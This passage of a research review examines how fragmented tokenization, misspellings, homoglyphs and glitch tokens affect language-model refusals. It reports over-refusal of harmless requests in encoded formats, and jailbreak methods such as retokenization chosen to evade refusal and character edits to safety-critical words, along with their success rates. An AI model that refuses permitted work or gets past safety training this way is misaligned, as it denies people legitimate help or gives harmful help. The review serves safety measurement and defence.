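All these rates depend on an automated judge. Wolf and colleagues checked theirs, Llama Guard, by reading 56 replies it had labelled unsafe. Of these, 39 complied harmfully with the request, nine were about something else, seven were refusals and one was degenerate text, which gives a precision of about 70%. If the same proportion applied to the 40% in the main experiment, the true rate would be about 28%. This correction is rough because only one person labelled the replies, which also predate the code fix. In a second sample of 50 replies on which the automated measures disagreed, Llama Guard flagged all 26 harmful ones, so it seems to overcount harmful replies far more than it misses them.

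A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave lower unsafe response rates than Llama Guard in every comparison. The gap was large for a control copy of OLMo-2 that the researchers had retrained on canonical prompts only. Its unsafe response rate under chosen retokenization was 32.5% with Llama Guard and 13.0% with HarmBench. The two judges mostly ranked the models in the same order.

Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, saw the same pattern with three judges. The judges' rankings were stable, but absolute levels varied by up to 18 percentage points in either direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that such judges are unreliable when the attack, the model or the data changes, and that obfuscated text can confuse them. This is a particular concern if a judge reads a misspelled request alongside the reply. A ten-point difference between two studies with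 different judges therefore means very little, but a difference within one study is easier to trust.

Garbled replies can inflate the measured rate of unsafe replies. Wolf and colleagues call a reply degenerate if it has fewer than three words, if fewer than a fifth of its words are distinct, or if it is long and so repetitive that it compresses to less than a fifth of its length. Degenerate replies contain nothing harmful, but Llama Guard judged 73% of them unsafe, compared with 16% of other replies. The researchers therefore stopped counting them as unsafe. This considerably lowered some unsafe rates for retrained models but hardly affects the figures above, because degenerate replies always made up less than 5% of the original models' replies.

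Small formatting errors can affect the measured rate as much as the judge does. An earlier version of the study put OLMo-2's rate under chosen retokenization at 56.5%. The code had left out a line break in the chat template and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and fixing both lowered the rate to 40.0%.

Some studies measure only how a reply begins, which is quicker but exaggerates the harm. Li and colleagues used character edits to fragment the safety-critical words in requests that five models had refused. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The edits removed the refusal at the first token of the reply for 80 to 100% of the requests. Only 48% of these flips led to harmful output (29 to 65% across models), so counting first tokens would have roughly doubled the apparent failure rate. A reply that doesn't open with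 a refusal may still decline a sentence later, misunderstand the request or offer nothing useful.

### Harmless requests as a control

A high refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that declines everything in an unfamiliar format looks perfectly safe on a test made up of harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measured how much this matters. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and presented both in plain text and in homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters. They then calculated a harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones:

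$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{benign}}$$

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Of the four models, Llama refused encoded harmful requests most often, but it refused harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests than Llama, but it still refused them more often than harmless ones.

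The encoded prompts also came inside a template that identified the text as encoded, and the template caused much of the damage. With plain text inside it, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, while Qwen refused only 12%. For Qwen, the altered characters reduced the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. The effect also depends on the encoding. With mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests, a gap of 18 points.

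An evaluator who tests only harmful requests can also miss real improvements. Over Tülu 3's post-training, its refusal rate on homoglyph-encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance. Its harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points over the same period because it refused far fewer harmless requests.

These percentages don't carry over to OLMo-2, because homoglyphs in a template are a much stranger input than a retokenized prompt, though tests on OLMo-2 still need a control. Blanket refusal can't explain why OLMo-2's unsafe replies increased, so this objection doesn't undermine the main finding of Wolf and colleagues. But it's unclear why the model replied safely to the other 60 to 80% of fragmented requests. It may have recognized the harm, refused because the text looked odd, or misread the request. The researchers gave their models misspelled harmless prompts,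 but they report only how the retrained versions compared with the original, so the original's harm gap on misspelled text is unknown.

The same study found that its judge of successful jailbreaks detected only the absence of a refusal. The judge flagged 61 to 70% of replies to harmless plain-text requests, where no jailbreak existed, and its score on harmful requests was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. Another judge made the opposite mistake and counted as refusals replies that only repeated the encoded text. The researchers list twelve defects in their methods, six of which made models look safer than they were.

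### Ordinary misspellings

Eight random substitutions are harsher than the mistakes most people make when they type. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested edits closer to real typing errors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They cite an estimate that more than 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. Their light condition made about three changes per message, such as a neighbouring-key typo, a mistimed capital letter or mistyped final punctuation. Their heavy condition put a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. An automated judge found that the edits preserved the user's intent in 94.6% of cases.

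In worked examples with Llama, light typos made no practical difference to the reply, whether the prompt was harmless or malicious. Heavy typos got a malicious prompt past the model's safety training, although its intent was still clear. An automated judge usually rated replies to clean and misspelled prompts as equivalent when the typos were light, but less often when they were heavy. Equivalence covers more than refusal, so a changed reply wasn't necessarily unsafe.

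*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested Google's small Gemma-2-2B on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that rewrites harmful requests in different styles. Misspelled requests produced unsafe replies 30.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for requests phrased as questions. However, the rates were similar for slang (31.6%) and uncommon dialects (28.0%), and slang does not necessarily break familiar words into unusual pieces. Much of the increase may therefore come from unfamiliar wording in general. Persuasion had a much larger effect than misspelling, as requests that invoked an authority produced unsafe replies 65.5% of the time.

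In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) studied deliberate text-message spellings, which change how a word looks but keep its sound. They found that tokenizers split safety-critical words spelled this way into harmless-looking pieces, and they consider tokenization the root cause of the resulting failures. But their prompts also mixed languages, and safety training can be weaker outside English, so a comparison that changed only the spelling would better support their conclusion.

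These studies of spelling differ too much to compare exactly, but the density of errors probably matters. Three slips in a long message may leave every important word intact, while eight substitutions in a short request are likely to change at least one. Li and colleagues found that edits to safety-related words in particular disrupted refusal, which fits this explanation.

All the misspelling results with published rates here come from open models of roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer. There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model seldom refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to harmful single-message requests slightly more often than other recent Claude models did. That summary does not give separate results for misspelled requests, so it is unclear whether the model handles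 them worse. Results from small models may not predict this well, since a more capable model is likely to read misspelled text more accurately and may also have had broader safety training.

### Mismatched generalization

The leading explanation for why models fail to refuse harmful requests they can understand is mismatched generalization, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed to explain several kinds of jailbreak. Safety training is much narrower than pretraining, so models can understand some inputs that their safety training didn't cover. They respond to these inputs competently, "but without safety considerations".

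The original example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time, had learned the encoding in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it. Their safety training probably included no Base64 instructions, and they complied with harmful requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English.

Fragmented text fits the same description. Models keep most of their benchmark accuracy on it, as the previous section described, and Li and colleagues found no intentionally fragmented prompts when they scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets. To check the scan, they planted fragmented prompts, and it detected at least 99% of those altered as heavily as the prompts in their tests. Commercial developers' private data may differ.

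For retokenization, the argument can be put more exactly. Let T(x) be the set of valid tokenizations of a prompt x, and let y be a reply. Training with canonical prompts directly shapes only

$$P(y \mid t_c)$$

and leaves the model's behaviour on the other |T(x)| − 1 tokenizations to whatever generalization happens to produce. The toy tokenizer allowed seven tokenizations of "table", so training would cover one and leave six. A full sentence has vastly more. A model could satisfy its safety training perfectly on the canonical version and still behave differently on every other one.

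If this account is right, harmful compliance should also peak at a moderate level of fragmentation, where the prompt is unusual enough to escape safety training but still clear enough to answer. Geh and colleagues found some support for this when they retokenized one harmful request at increasing distances from its canonical tokenization. They scored replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for relevant answers that didn't refuse. The scores of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose and then fell, while those of OLMo-2-7B tended to keep rising. They suggest that the smaller model gradually lost the meaning of the request, while the larger one retained it. Because the experiment used only one request, it illustrates the prediction more than it tests it.

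If the explanation is right, making models more capable won't solve the problem and could make it worse. A stronger model can read more kinds of unusual text, and its safety training may not cover them. Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The three models that Wolf and colleagues attacked are too similar in size, and too different in their training, to show whether vulnerability grows with capability.

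Mismatched generalization explains missed refusals by gaps in the safety training data, but it doesn't specify what goes wrong inside the model. A model whose safety training never covered fragmented text might not recognize the harm, or might recognize it and still not refuse.

Unfamiliar input can also make a model refuse more often. Mistral refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in homoglyphs. A model may refuse too little or too much when input falls outside the range of its safety training, and which happens seems to depend on the model and on how the text is altered.

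## Studies of model internals: how split words are put back together

A model might fail to refuse a fragmented request because it never puts the fragmented word back together. Models have to reassemble words even in ordinary text, because their vocabularies leave out many rarer words. Llama 2's tokenizer, for instance, cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has anything to do with compass directions. In word reconstruction, which researchers usually call detokenization, a model's early layers combine such pieces into a representation of the whole word.

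In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "ort" can't contain anything about "astern". Within a split word, only the vector at the last piece can include information about the whole word, so most studies of reconstruction examine that vector.

### Reading the whole word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier predicted from the vector at the last token whether a sequence was a real word. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Using the second-to-last token instead, it reached only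 61%, so it wasn't just detecting pieces that often occur together. The real words it got wrong were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

To test whether the model also identifies which word it has read, the researchers took words that are normally single tokens and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they used a variant of the logit lens to compare the vector at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a word as recovered if the closest embedding was that of the original word. They then repeated the test with typos instead of splits.

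Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers copied the vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, then checked whether the model wrote the correct word.

| Type of word | Example | Recovery at the best layer | Recovery in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split | ca, ts | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | de, vel, oment | about 40% | 66% |
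| Word with no token of its own | un, h, appiness | 64% | 77.4% |

Typos did far more damage than splits, even though both left words in two to five pieces. The pieces of a split word still spell it correctly, but a typo changes or removes some letters. The test is also strict about typos, because the closest embedding must be that of the correctly spelled word.

The last row comes from a different method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words they never recovered may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can represent as units. The model may instead have recognized some of these words but been unable to write them out from a transplanted vector.

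Correcting typos seems to involve much of the network. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons and attention heads that are especially active when the input contains typos. They found neurons in the early and late layers that fix typos using nearby text, and either group can do this alone. Neurons in the middle layers do most of the correction that depends on wider context. The same neurons and heads also help the model process ordinary text.

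### Token erasure

Information about the separate pieces of a split word seems to fade as the model forms a representation of the whole word at the last piece. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at a position, or one of its neighbours, from the vector at that position. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop.

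The researchers turned this effect into an erasure score. Let δ(t, i) be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}$$

where s(t, i) is +1 if the neighbouring token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. The score is high when the vectors lose information about the sequence's own pieces but keep information about the words before it.

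Feucht and colleagues used the score to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that the models treat as units. For Llama 2, they found about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the search found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and others were phrases such as "gold medalists". A high score may therefore indicate that a model has combined some tokens, but a low score is poor evidence that it has not.

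### How closely a split word matches the whole word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured success by comparing two runs of the same model, one on the split word and one on the whole word. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine between the two resulting vectors near the end of the network:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{(n-2)}_{\text{split}},\; h^{(n-2)}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

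Here n is the number of layers, and the split word's vector comes from the position of its last piece. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the researchers made the comparison at layer 30, counting from 0. They avoided the final layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

Canonicity tracks how often the model predicts the same next token after a split word as after the whole word. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% for the lowest fifth. Results can differ widely between splits of the same word.

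| Word | Most likely next tokens after the whole word | Split | Canonicity | Most likely next tokens after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | in, on, below | sh, own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| | | show, n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | household, income, sal | med, ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| | | media, n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

A split that leaves a recognizable word intact can make the result worse. When "shown" is split into "show" and "n", the model treats the "n" as the start of a new word and predicts "nights". Similarly, it continues "media" and "n" with "nation". This might help explain why Wolf and colleagues found that most single splits do little harm and a few do a great deal, although they didn't measure canonicity.

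Canonicity measures how closely a model's representation of a split word matches its representation of the whole word. As Busigin and Pinter acknowledge, a model could represent a split word differently and still use it correctly, so low canonicity does not always mean that the model has failed to recognize the word.

### How attention and the MLP combine two pieces

Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs of split words to find out which parts of the model combine the pieces. The two words in each pair share one piece, but one split is successful and the other fails. For example, po+or has a canonicity of 0.91, and err+or has 0.48. Because the last piece is the same, the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring information about that piece to the last position. Other pairs share the first piece, such as fo+lder (0.94) and fo+od (0.51). In these, the difference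 depends on how the model processes the last piece.

The researchers then used activation patching. They copied the output of one component, at the last piece, from the successful run into the failed run. After letting the failed run finish, they measured how much closer its layer 30 vector had moved to that of the successful word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

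Each c is the cosine similarity to the whole-word vector of the successful word. The patch tests whether a run that began with err+or can end up representing "poor", rather than repairing "error".

In 6,409 pairs with different first pieces, copying the layer 1 attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component. The average cosine rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful splits. In 6,254 pairs with different last pieces, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Layer 1 attention therefore carries information about the first piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

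The effect is largely specific to reconstruction. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Patching between ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed 6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Patching attention also made the model's most likely next token match the one after the whole word more often, in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. The researchers chose pairs with a large difference in canonicity, so these figures describe clear successes and failures.

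Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the attention effect, and together they close 39% of the gap. Their output at the last position is only slightly aligned with the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine of 0.053. Most of the assembly seems to happen in the MLP, with attention supplying a little information about the first piece.

Researchers disagree about how the MLP does this. Kaplan and colleagues argue that MLP layers retrieve the word from the inner lexicon. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then deleted the MLP updates that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little effect. In a second test, they split the names of countries and had the model name the capitals. Deleting the matching updates reduced accuracy from 88% to 41%,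 but deleting random updates also reduced it, to 74%.

Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the output of the layer 1 MLP from zero to four times its normal size. It rose from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because scaling the MLP's output tests how later layers respond to it, and those layers could respond just as smoothly to a vector that the MLP had looked up. Kaplan and colleagues also describe the lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word, so the two accounts may not differ much.

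### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take a few more layers to put back together. In Llama 2 7B, copying the whole residual vector at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The middle pieces help by relaying information about the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, canonicity fell by up to 9% for words in three pieces and 21% for words in five.

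By layer 2, the vector contains enough information for the remaining layers to produce the right representation. Kaplan and colleagues could read split words with high accuracy only from layer 8 of the same model because they used the logit lens, which succeeds only once the vector itself resembles the word's input embedding.

Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families and had up to about 7 billion parameters. The number of layers needed depended on how a model represents token positions. Six models, including Llama 2, use rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens. These models closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers. Models such as GPT-2, which learn a separate vector for each absolute position, took five to ten layers. The researchers suggest that these models first have to identify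 the previous token, but they haven't tested this explanation.

### Predicting failure from the early layers

If reconstruction happens mostly in the early layers, the vectors there should already show whether it will succeed. To test this, Busigin and Pinter ranked splits by canonicity and took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures. They then found a direction in an early layer that separates the two groups, using difference-of-means, the method Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. They use a new split's position along this direction to predict whether reconstruction will succeed.

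In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the method separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across all twelve models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. The test left out the middle 60% of splits, where success is only partial, so the method would probably be less accurate on a random sample.

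### Recovering words from single letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the most extreme form of fragmentation, one token per character. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they compared internal vectors with the model's input embeddings. At each layer ℓ, they took the five closest tokens at every character position and pooled them into a set P. If T is the set of distinct tokens in the canonical version of the text, the word recovery score is

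$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}$$

For example, if a question has ten distinct canonical tokens and eight of them appear in the pooled set, the score is 0.8, or 80%. Because a match can come from any position in the text, the score may include chance matches. When the researchers counted only matches within a word's own letters, the scores were slightly lower but followed the same pattern.

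They tested three instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the range across benchmarks, using each model's highest score in any layer.

| Model | Highest word recovery score | Accuracy lost with character tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7 to 96.8 | 3.5 to 7.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9 to 71.2 | 30.8 to 35.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.1 to 55.4 | 2.3 to 9.1 points |

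Longer tokens were generally harder to recover, especially for Qwen, whose score fell from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for tokens of five or more characters. The models recovered words in a similar way from text cut into random valid pieces instead of single letters.

A readable word in the vectors could be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, Yang and colleagues removed the recovered word's direction from the vectors at its letters:

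$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Here h is the vector at one of the word's letters, h′ is the vector that replaces it, and w is the output embedding of the word's token. They applied the removal from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in an early layer but hardly changed when it began late, presumably because the model had already used the word by then. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy.

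The researchers don't describe a control in which they removed the direction of an unrelated word. Such a control would be useful because random deletions alone lowered Llama 2's score on the capital cities test by 14 points.

Yang and colleagues found further support for this conclusion by blocking attention between the letters of a word. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery scores throughout the network, and accuracy dropped much more when they blocked early layers than when they blocked late ones. In one example, a model received "What is the capital of France?" split into letters and gave "Paris" a probability of more than 99.9%. With attention blocked only within "France", the probability fell to 18%, and the next most likely answers were Rome, at 17%, and Berlin, at 12%. The top answers were still capital cities, but the model no longer reliably identified the country.

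### Why Qwen recovers less but answers better

Qwen's word recovery scores are lower than Llama's on every benchmark, but Qwen loses far less accuracy when text is fragmented. This is puzzling if word recovery explains how models handle fragmented text.

Timing may be part of the explanation, because the table uses each model's highest score in any layer, and Llama recovers most of its words in the middle and late layers, where removing them makes little difference to its answers. Early recovery is a better guide within a model family. When Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen-2.5, the larger models had stronger early recovery and lost less accuracy on a set of school science questions. The model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 24.5 points, the one with 3 billion lost 6.7, and the one with 7 billion lost 2.3. The two Gemma models they tested followed the same pattern.

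The layer at which a model recovers words doesn't explain the differences between model families. Mistral-7B recovers words about as well as Qwen-2.5-7B at similar layers, but it lost 58.4 points on the same questions. The researchers found that neither differences in attention design nor differences in how models store their embeddings could account for this.

The score may also underestimate what Qwen recovers. It counts a word as recovered only if the vector lies close to that word's input embedding, and Qwen may represent recovered words differently. Comparing Qwen's runs on whole and split words, as the canonicity measure does, could test this, but Qwen was not among the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter studied. Until someone resolves the puzzle, a low recovery score is weak evidence that a model has failed to understand a word, particularly in comparisons between model families.

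### Differences that remain at the end of the prompt

Even if a model reconstructs the words, a different segmentation can leave it in a different internal state at the end of the prompt. Jain and colleagues measured this in OLMo-2-7B, using prompts from the set of Python problems described earlier. For each retokenization μ, they took the vector h at the prompt's final token and subtracted the vector from the canonical version:

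$$x_\ell^{\mu} = h_\ell^{\mu} - h_\ell^{0}$$

They averaged this displacement over many retokenizations. The length of the average measures how far retokenization shifts the model's state in a consistent direction, and the variance measures how much the displacement varies between retokenizations.

During pretraining, the average displacement shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the last one. Prompts with typos produced the same pattern. These changes occurred over the course of training, so they don't show that displacement shrinks steadily from layer to layer in a finished model. The displacement never disappeared, which fits the finding that retokenization can change whether the model solves a problem.

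The growth in the last layer may be partly a change of scale, because in this analysis the last layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, which rescales the vector. A measure that depends less on scale, such as the cosine between the two vectors, would help distinguish a change of scale from a real divergence.

*TokDrift* (2025) used cosine similarity to compare models' internal vectors before and after small rewrites of computer code that change its tokenization. For some changes in spacing, the vectors remained quite different even in the middle layers, which the paper treats as the best place to look for meaning. Models evidently don't cancel out every change in tokenization by the middle of the network.

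The final position of the prompt matters for safety because researchers mainly read the refusal signal there. But Jain and colleagues used programming problems and models that had not yet undergone safety training, so their results don't show whether the displacement affects refusal.

### Failed reconstruction as a cause of missed refusals

All these experiments used ordinary words and tasks, such as encyclopedia text, capital cities and science questions. None measured reconstruction in harmful requests, so any conclusion about refusal is an inference.

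When a word that normally has its own token is split into several, the model can usually reconstruct it, but failures may still be common in whole sentences. Kaplan and colleagues recovered 93.2% of split words in at least one layer of Llama 2. If each word were recovered independently at that rate, a request with ten split words would have only about a 49% chance (0.932^10) of having them all recovered. Most of the failures would probably involve words that don't make the request harmful. Failure is more likely for misspelled words, about a third of which the researchers did not recover in any layer.

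However, a complete failure to reconstruct the key word poorly explains replies that provide the harmful help. A model that has lost the word should answer about something else, much as the model in the "France" example considered Rome and Berlin. If its answer is relevant, it must have recovered the word well enough to use it or inferred it from the context. Complete failure could better explain the irrelevant replies that Wolf and colleagues found among those their judge had labelled unsafe.

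Partial reconstruction might leave the harmfulness signal too weak. This possibility is harder to rule out because canonicity varies continuously and many splits fall between clear success and clear failure. Late reconstruction could have a similar effect if the model recovered the word only after the layers that assess harm. However, Yang and colleagues found that words recovered late made little difference to a model's answers, so a model that recovered the key word too late to detect the harm might also struggle to answer the request.

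Wolf and colleagues found that retokenizations chosen to evade refusal weaken the refusal signal, but make the topic of a harmful request no harder to read than random retokenizations do. This suggests that the failure occurs after the model has put the split words back together.

Another gap in the evidence is words that have no token of their own, which Busigin and Pinter had to leave out because canonicity requires a whole-word vector for comparison. They point out that these include many rare words, technical terms and names, for which reconstruction may matter most. Some harmful requests depend on such terms, which a model has to reconstruct even when the user spells them correctly.

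The early-layer predictor could help determine how often a model answers a fragmented harmful request because it failed to reconstruct the key word, at least for words that have their own token. Researchers could apply the predictor to the key word in such requests and compare the requests the model refuses with those it answers. If failed reconstruction causes the missed refusals, the predictor should indicate failure much more often in the requests the model answers.

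## Surveys of vocabularies: glitch tokens that carry no learned meaning

A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that appeared so rarely in training that it has no reliable meaning for the model. A model can often reconstruct a fragmented word from its pieces, but a glitch token has no pieces from which to reconstruct a meaning.

In February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins described a set of strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically, even at settings that should always produce the same reply. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a later version of GPT-3 to repeat it, and the model answered "Distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that they first noticed these tokens because their vectors lay closest to the centre of the 50,257-token vocabulary. A commenter on *solidgoldmagikarp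 plus prompt generation* then found several of the strings in a list of usernames. Later, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* traced all but two of the still unexplained tokens by searching a recreation of GPT-2's training data.

### How a token ends up almost unused

Developers often build a tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If the username rarely appears in the model's training text, the token's embedding stays close to its random starting values.

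Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provide good evidence for this explanation. In GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same data for the tokenizer and the model, they confirmed only 10 of 993 suspicious tokens as under-trained. They confirmed 178 of 993 in OLMo, which has essentially the same tokenizer but different training data, and 200 of 999 in GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer.

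BPE can also produce nearly unused tokens by itself, because it keeps every intermediate piece it creates. The toy tokenizer described earlier had to create "ble" before it could create "table". If almost every "ble" in the training text is part of "table", the model will almost never receive "ble" as a separate token. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from the Qwen models' tokenizer, such as "includ" and "delet", which are left over from building "include" and "delete".

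To find leftover pieces, they calculate how often a token survives as a separate token:

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

F₁ is the number of times the token appears in the final tokenized text, and F₂ is the number of times it becomes part of a longer token. If "ble" forms 1,000 times and 980 of these become part of "table", R is 0.02.

A low ratio is not enough to identify a leftover piece, because useful words such as "import" and prefixes such as "re" also tend to merge into longer tokens. The researchers therefore measure how varied a token's neighbours are. For the token that follows t, the entropy is

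$$S_{\text{right}}(t) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid t)\,\log p(s \mid t)$$

and they take the lower of the left and right values. Only a few endings can follow "includ", so its score is low, whereas many different words can follow "import".

By this test, leftover pieces make up between 4.1% (BLOOM) and 10.4% (Gemma-3) of the tokens written in plain English characters, with Qwen at 5.1% and Llama-3 at 8.1%. These percentages are rough because most developers don't release their training data, so Sun and colleagues counted frequencies in a large collection of English web pages instead. They also used different thresholds for different kinds of tokenizer. A leftover piece isn't necessarily a glitch token, since a model may have seen "includ" often enough to know roughly what it means.

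### Finding glitch tokens

Land and Bartolo look for under-trained tokens by examining a model's weights. These tokens often have unusually short input embedding vectors. The model also learns never to predict tokens that don't appear in its training text, which pushes their output vectors in a common direction. Land and Bartolo rank the vocabulary by such indicators, then ask the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens. They typically find that 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained.

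In their 2024 survey, Li and colleagues relied on behaviour alone. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and counted any failure as a glitch. Across three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in total, they found 7,895 glitch tokens, which they sorted into five types:

- joined words, such as "ByPrimaryKey"
- strings of letters that form no word, such as "davidjl"
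- strings of punctuation or symbols
- mixtures of letters and symbols, such as "\GeneratedValue"
- tokens with characters outside the basic English set, such as "réalis"

The models responded with misspellings, unrelated answers, random characters, repetitions of the question or, occasionally, a statement that they couldn't help. Two sizes of Llama 2 with the same tokenizer shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, so a vocabulary list alone can't show which tokens will fail in a given model.

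*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared how Llama-2-7B processed 6,425 prompts containing glitch tokens and the same number containing normal ones. Normal tokens produced tightly clustered MLP activations, while those from glitch tokens were widely scattered. Attention patterns also differed. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, well after the early layers that reconstruct split words. The paper concludes that a small initial disturbance grows as it passes through the network. But late layers also prepare the reply, so some of the difference may come from the model preparing a wrong answer.

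Their detector, GlitchProber, tests a tenth of the vocabulary, trains a classifier on the resulting activations and uses it to flag suspicious tokens among the rest. This took an average of 89 minutes across five models, compared with almost 27 hours for testing every token. GlitchProber found 64.47% of the glitch tokens, while GlitchHunter, Li and colleagues' detector based on clusters of embeddings, found 26.52%. Li and colleagues had reported 63.20% for GlitchHunter on a different set of models. GlitchProber's precision was 100%, as expected, since it retests every token it flags. Its reported average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.86, but perfect precision with 64.47% recall allows at most 0.78.

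Newer detectors outperform GlitchHunter. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that make a model highly uncertain about its output when it has to repeat them. Among the first 2,000 candidates per model, it found an average of 980 glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 83 for GlitchHunter. Land and Bartolo's simple embedding check still did slightly better on Qwen-2.5-7B. The comparison did not include GlitchProber.

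*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz and reported that it detects more glitch tokens than earlier methods. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, then ran GlitchQuiz's three tasks on the entire vocabularies of ten models. Testing every token takes longer but avoids relying on a detector that may miss some glitch tokens.

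### Why the counts differ so much

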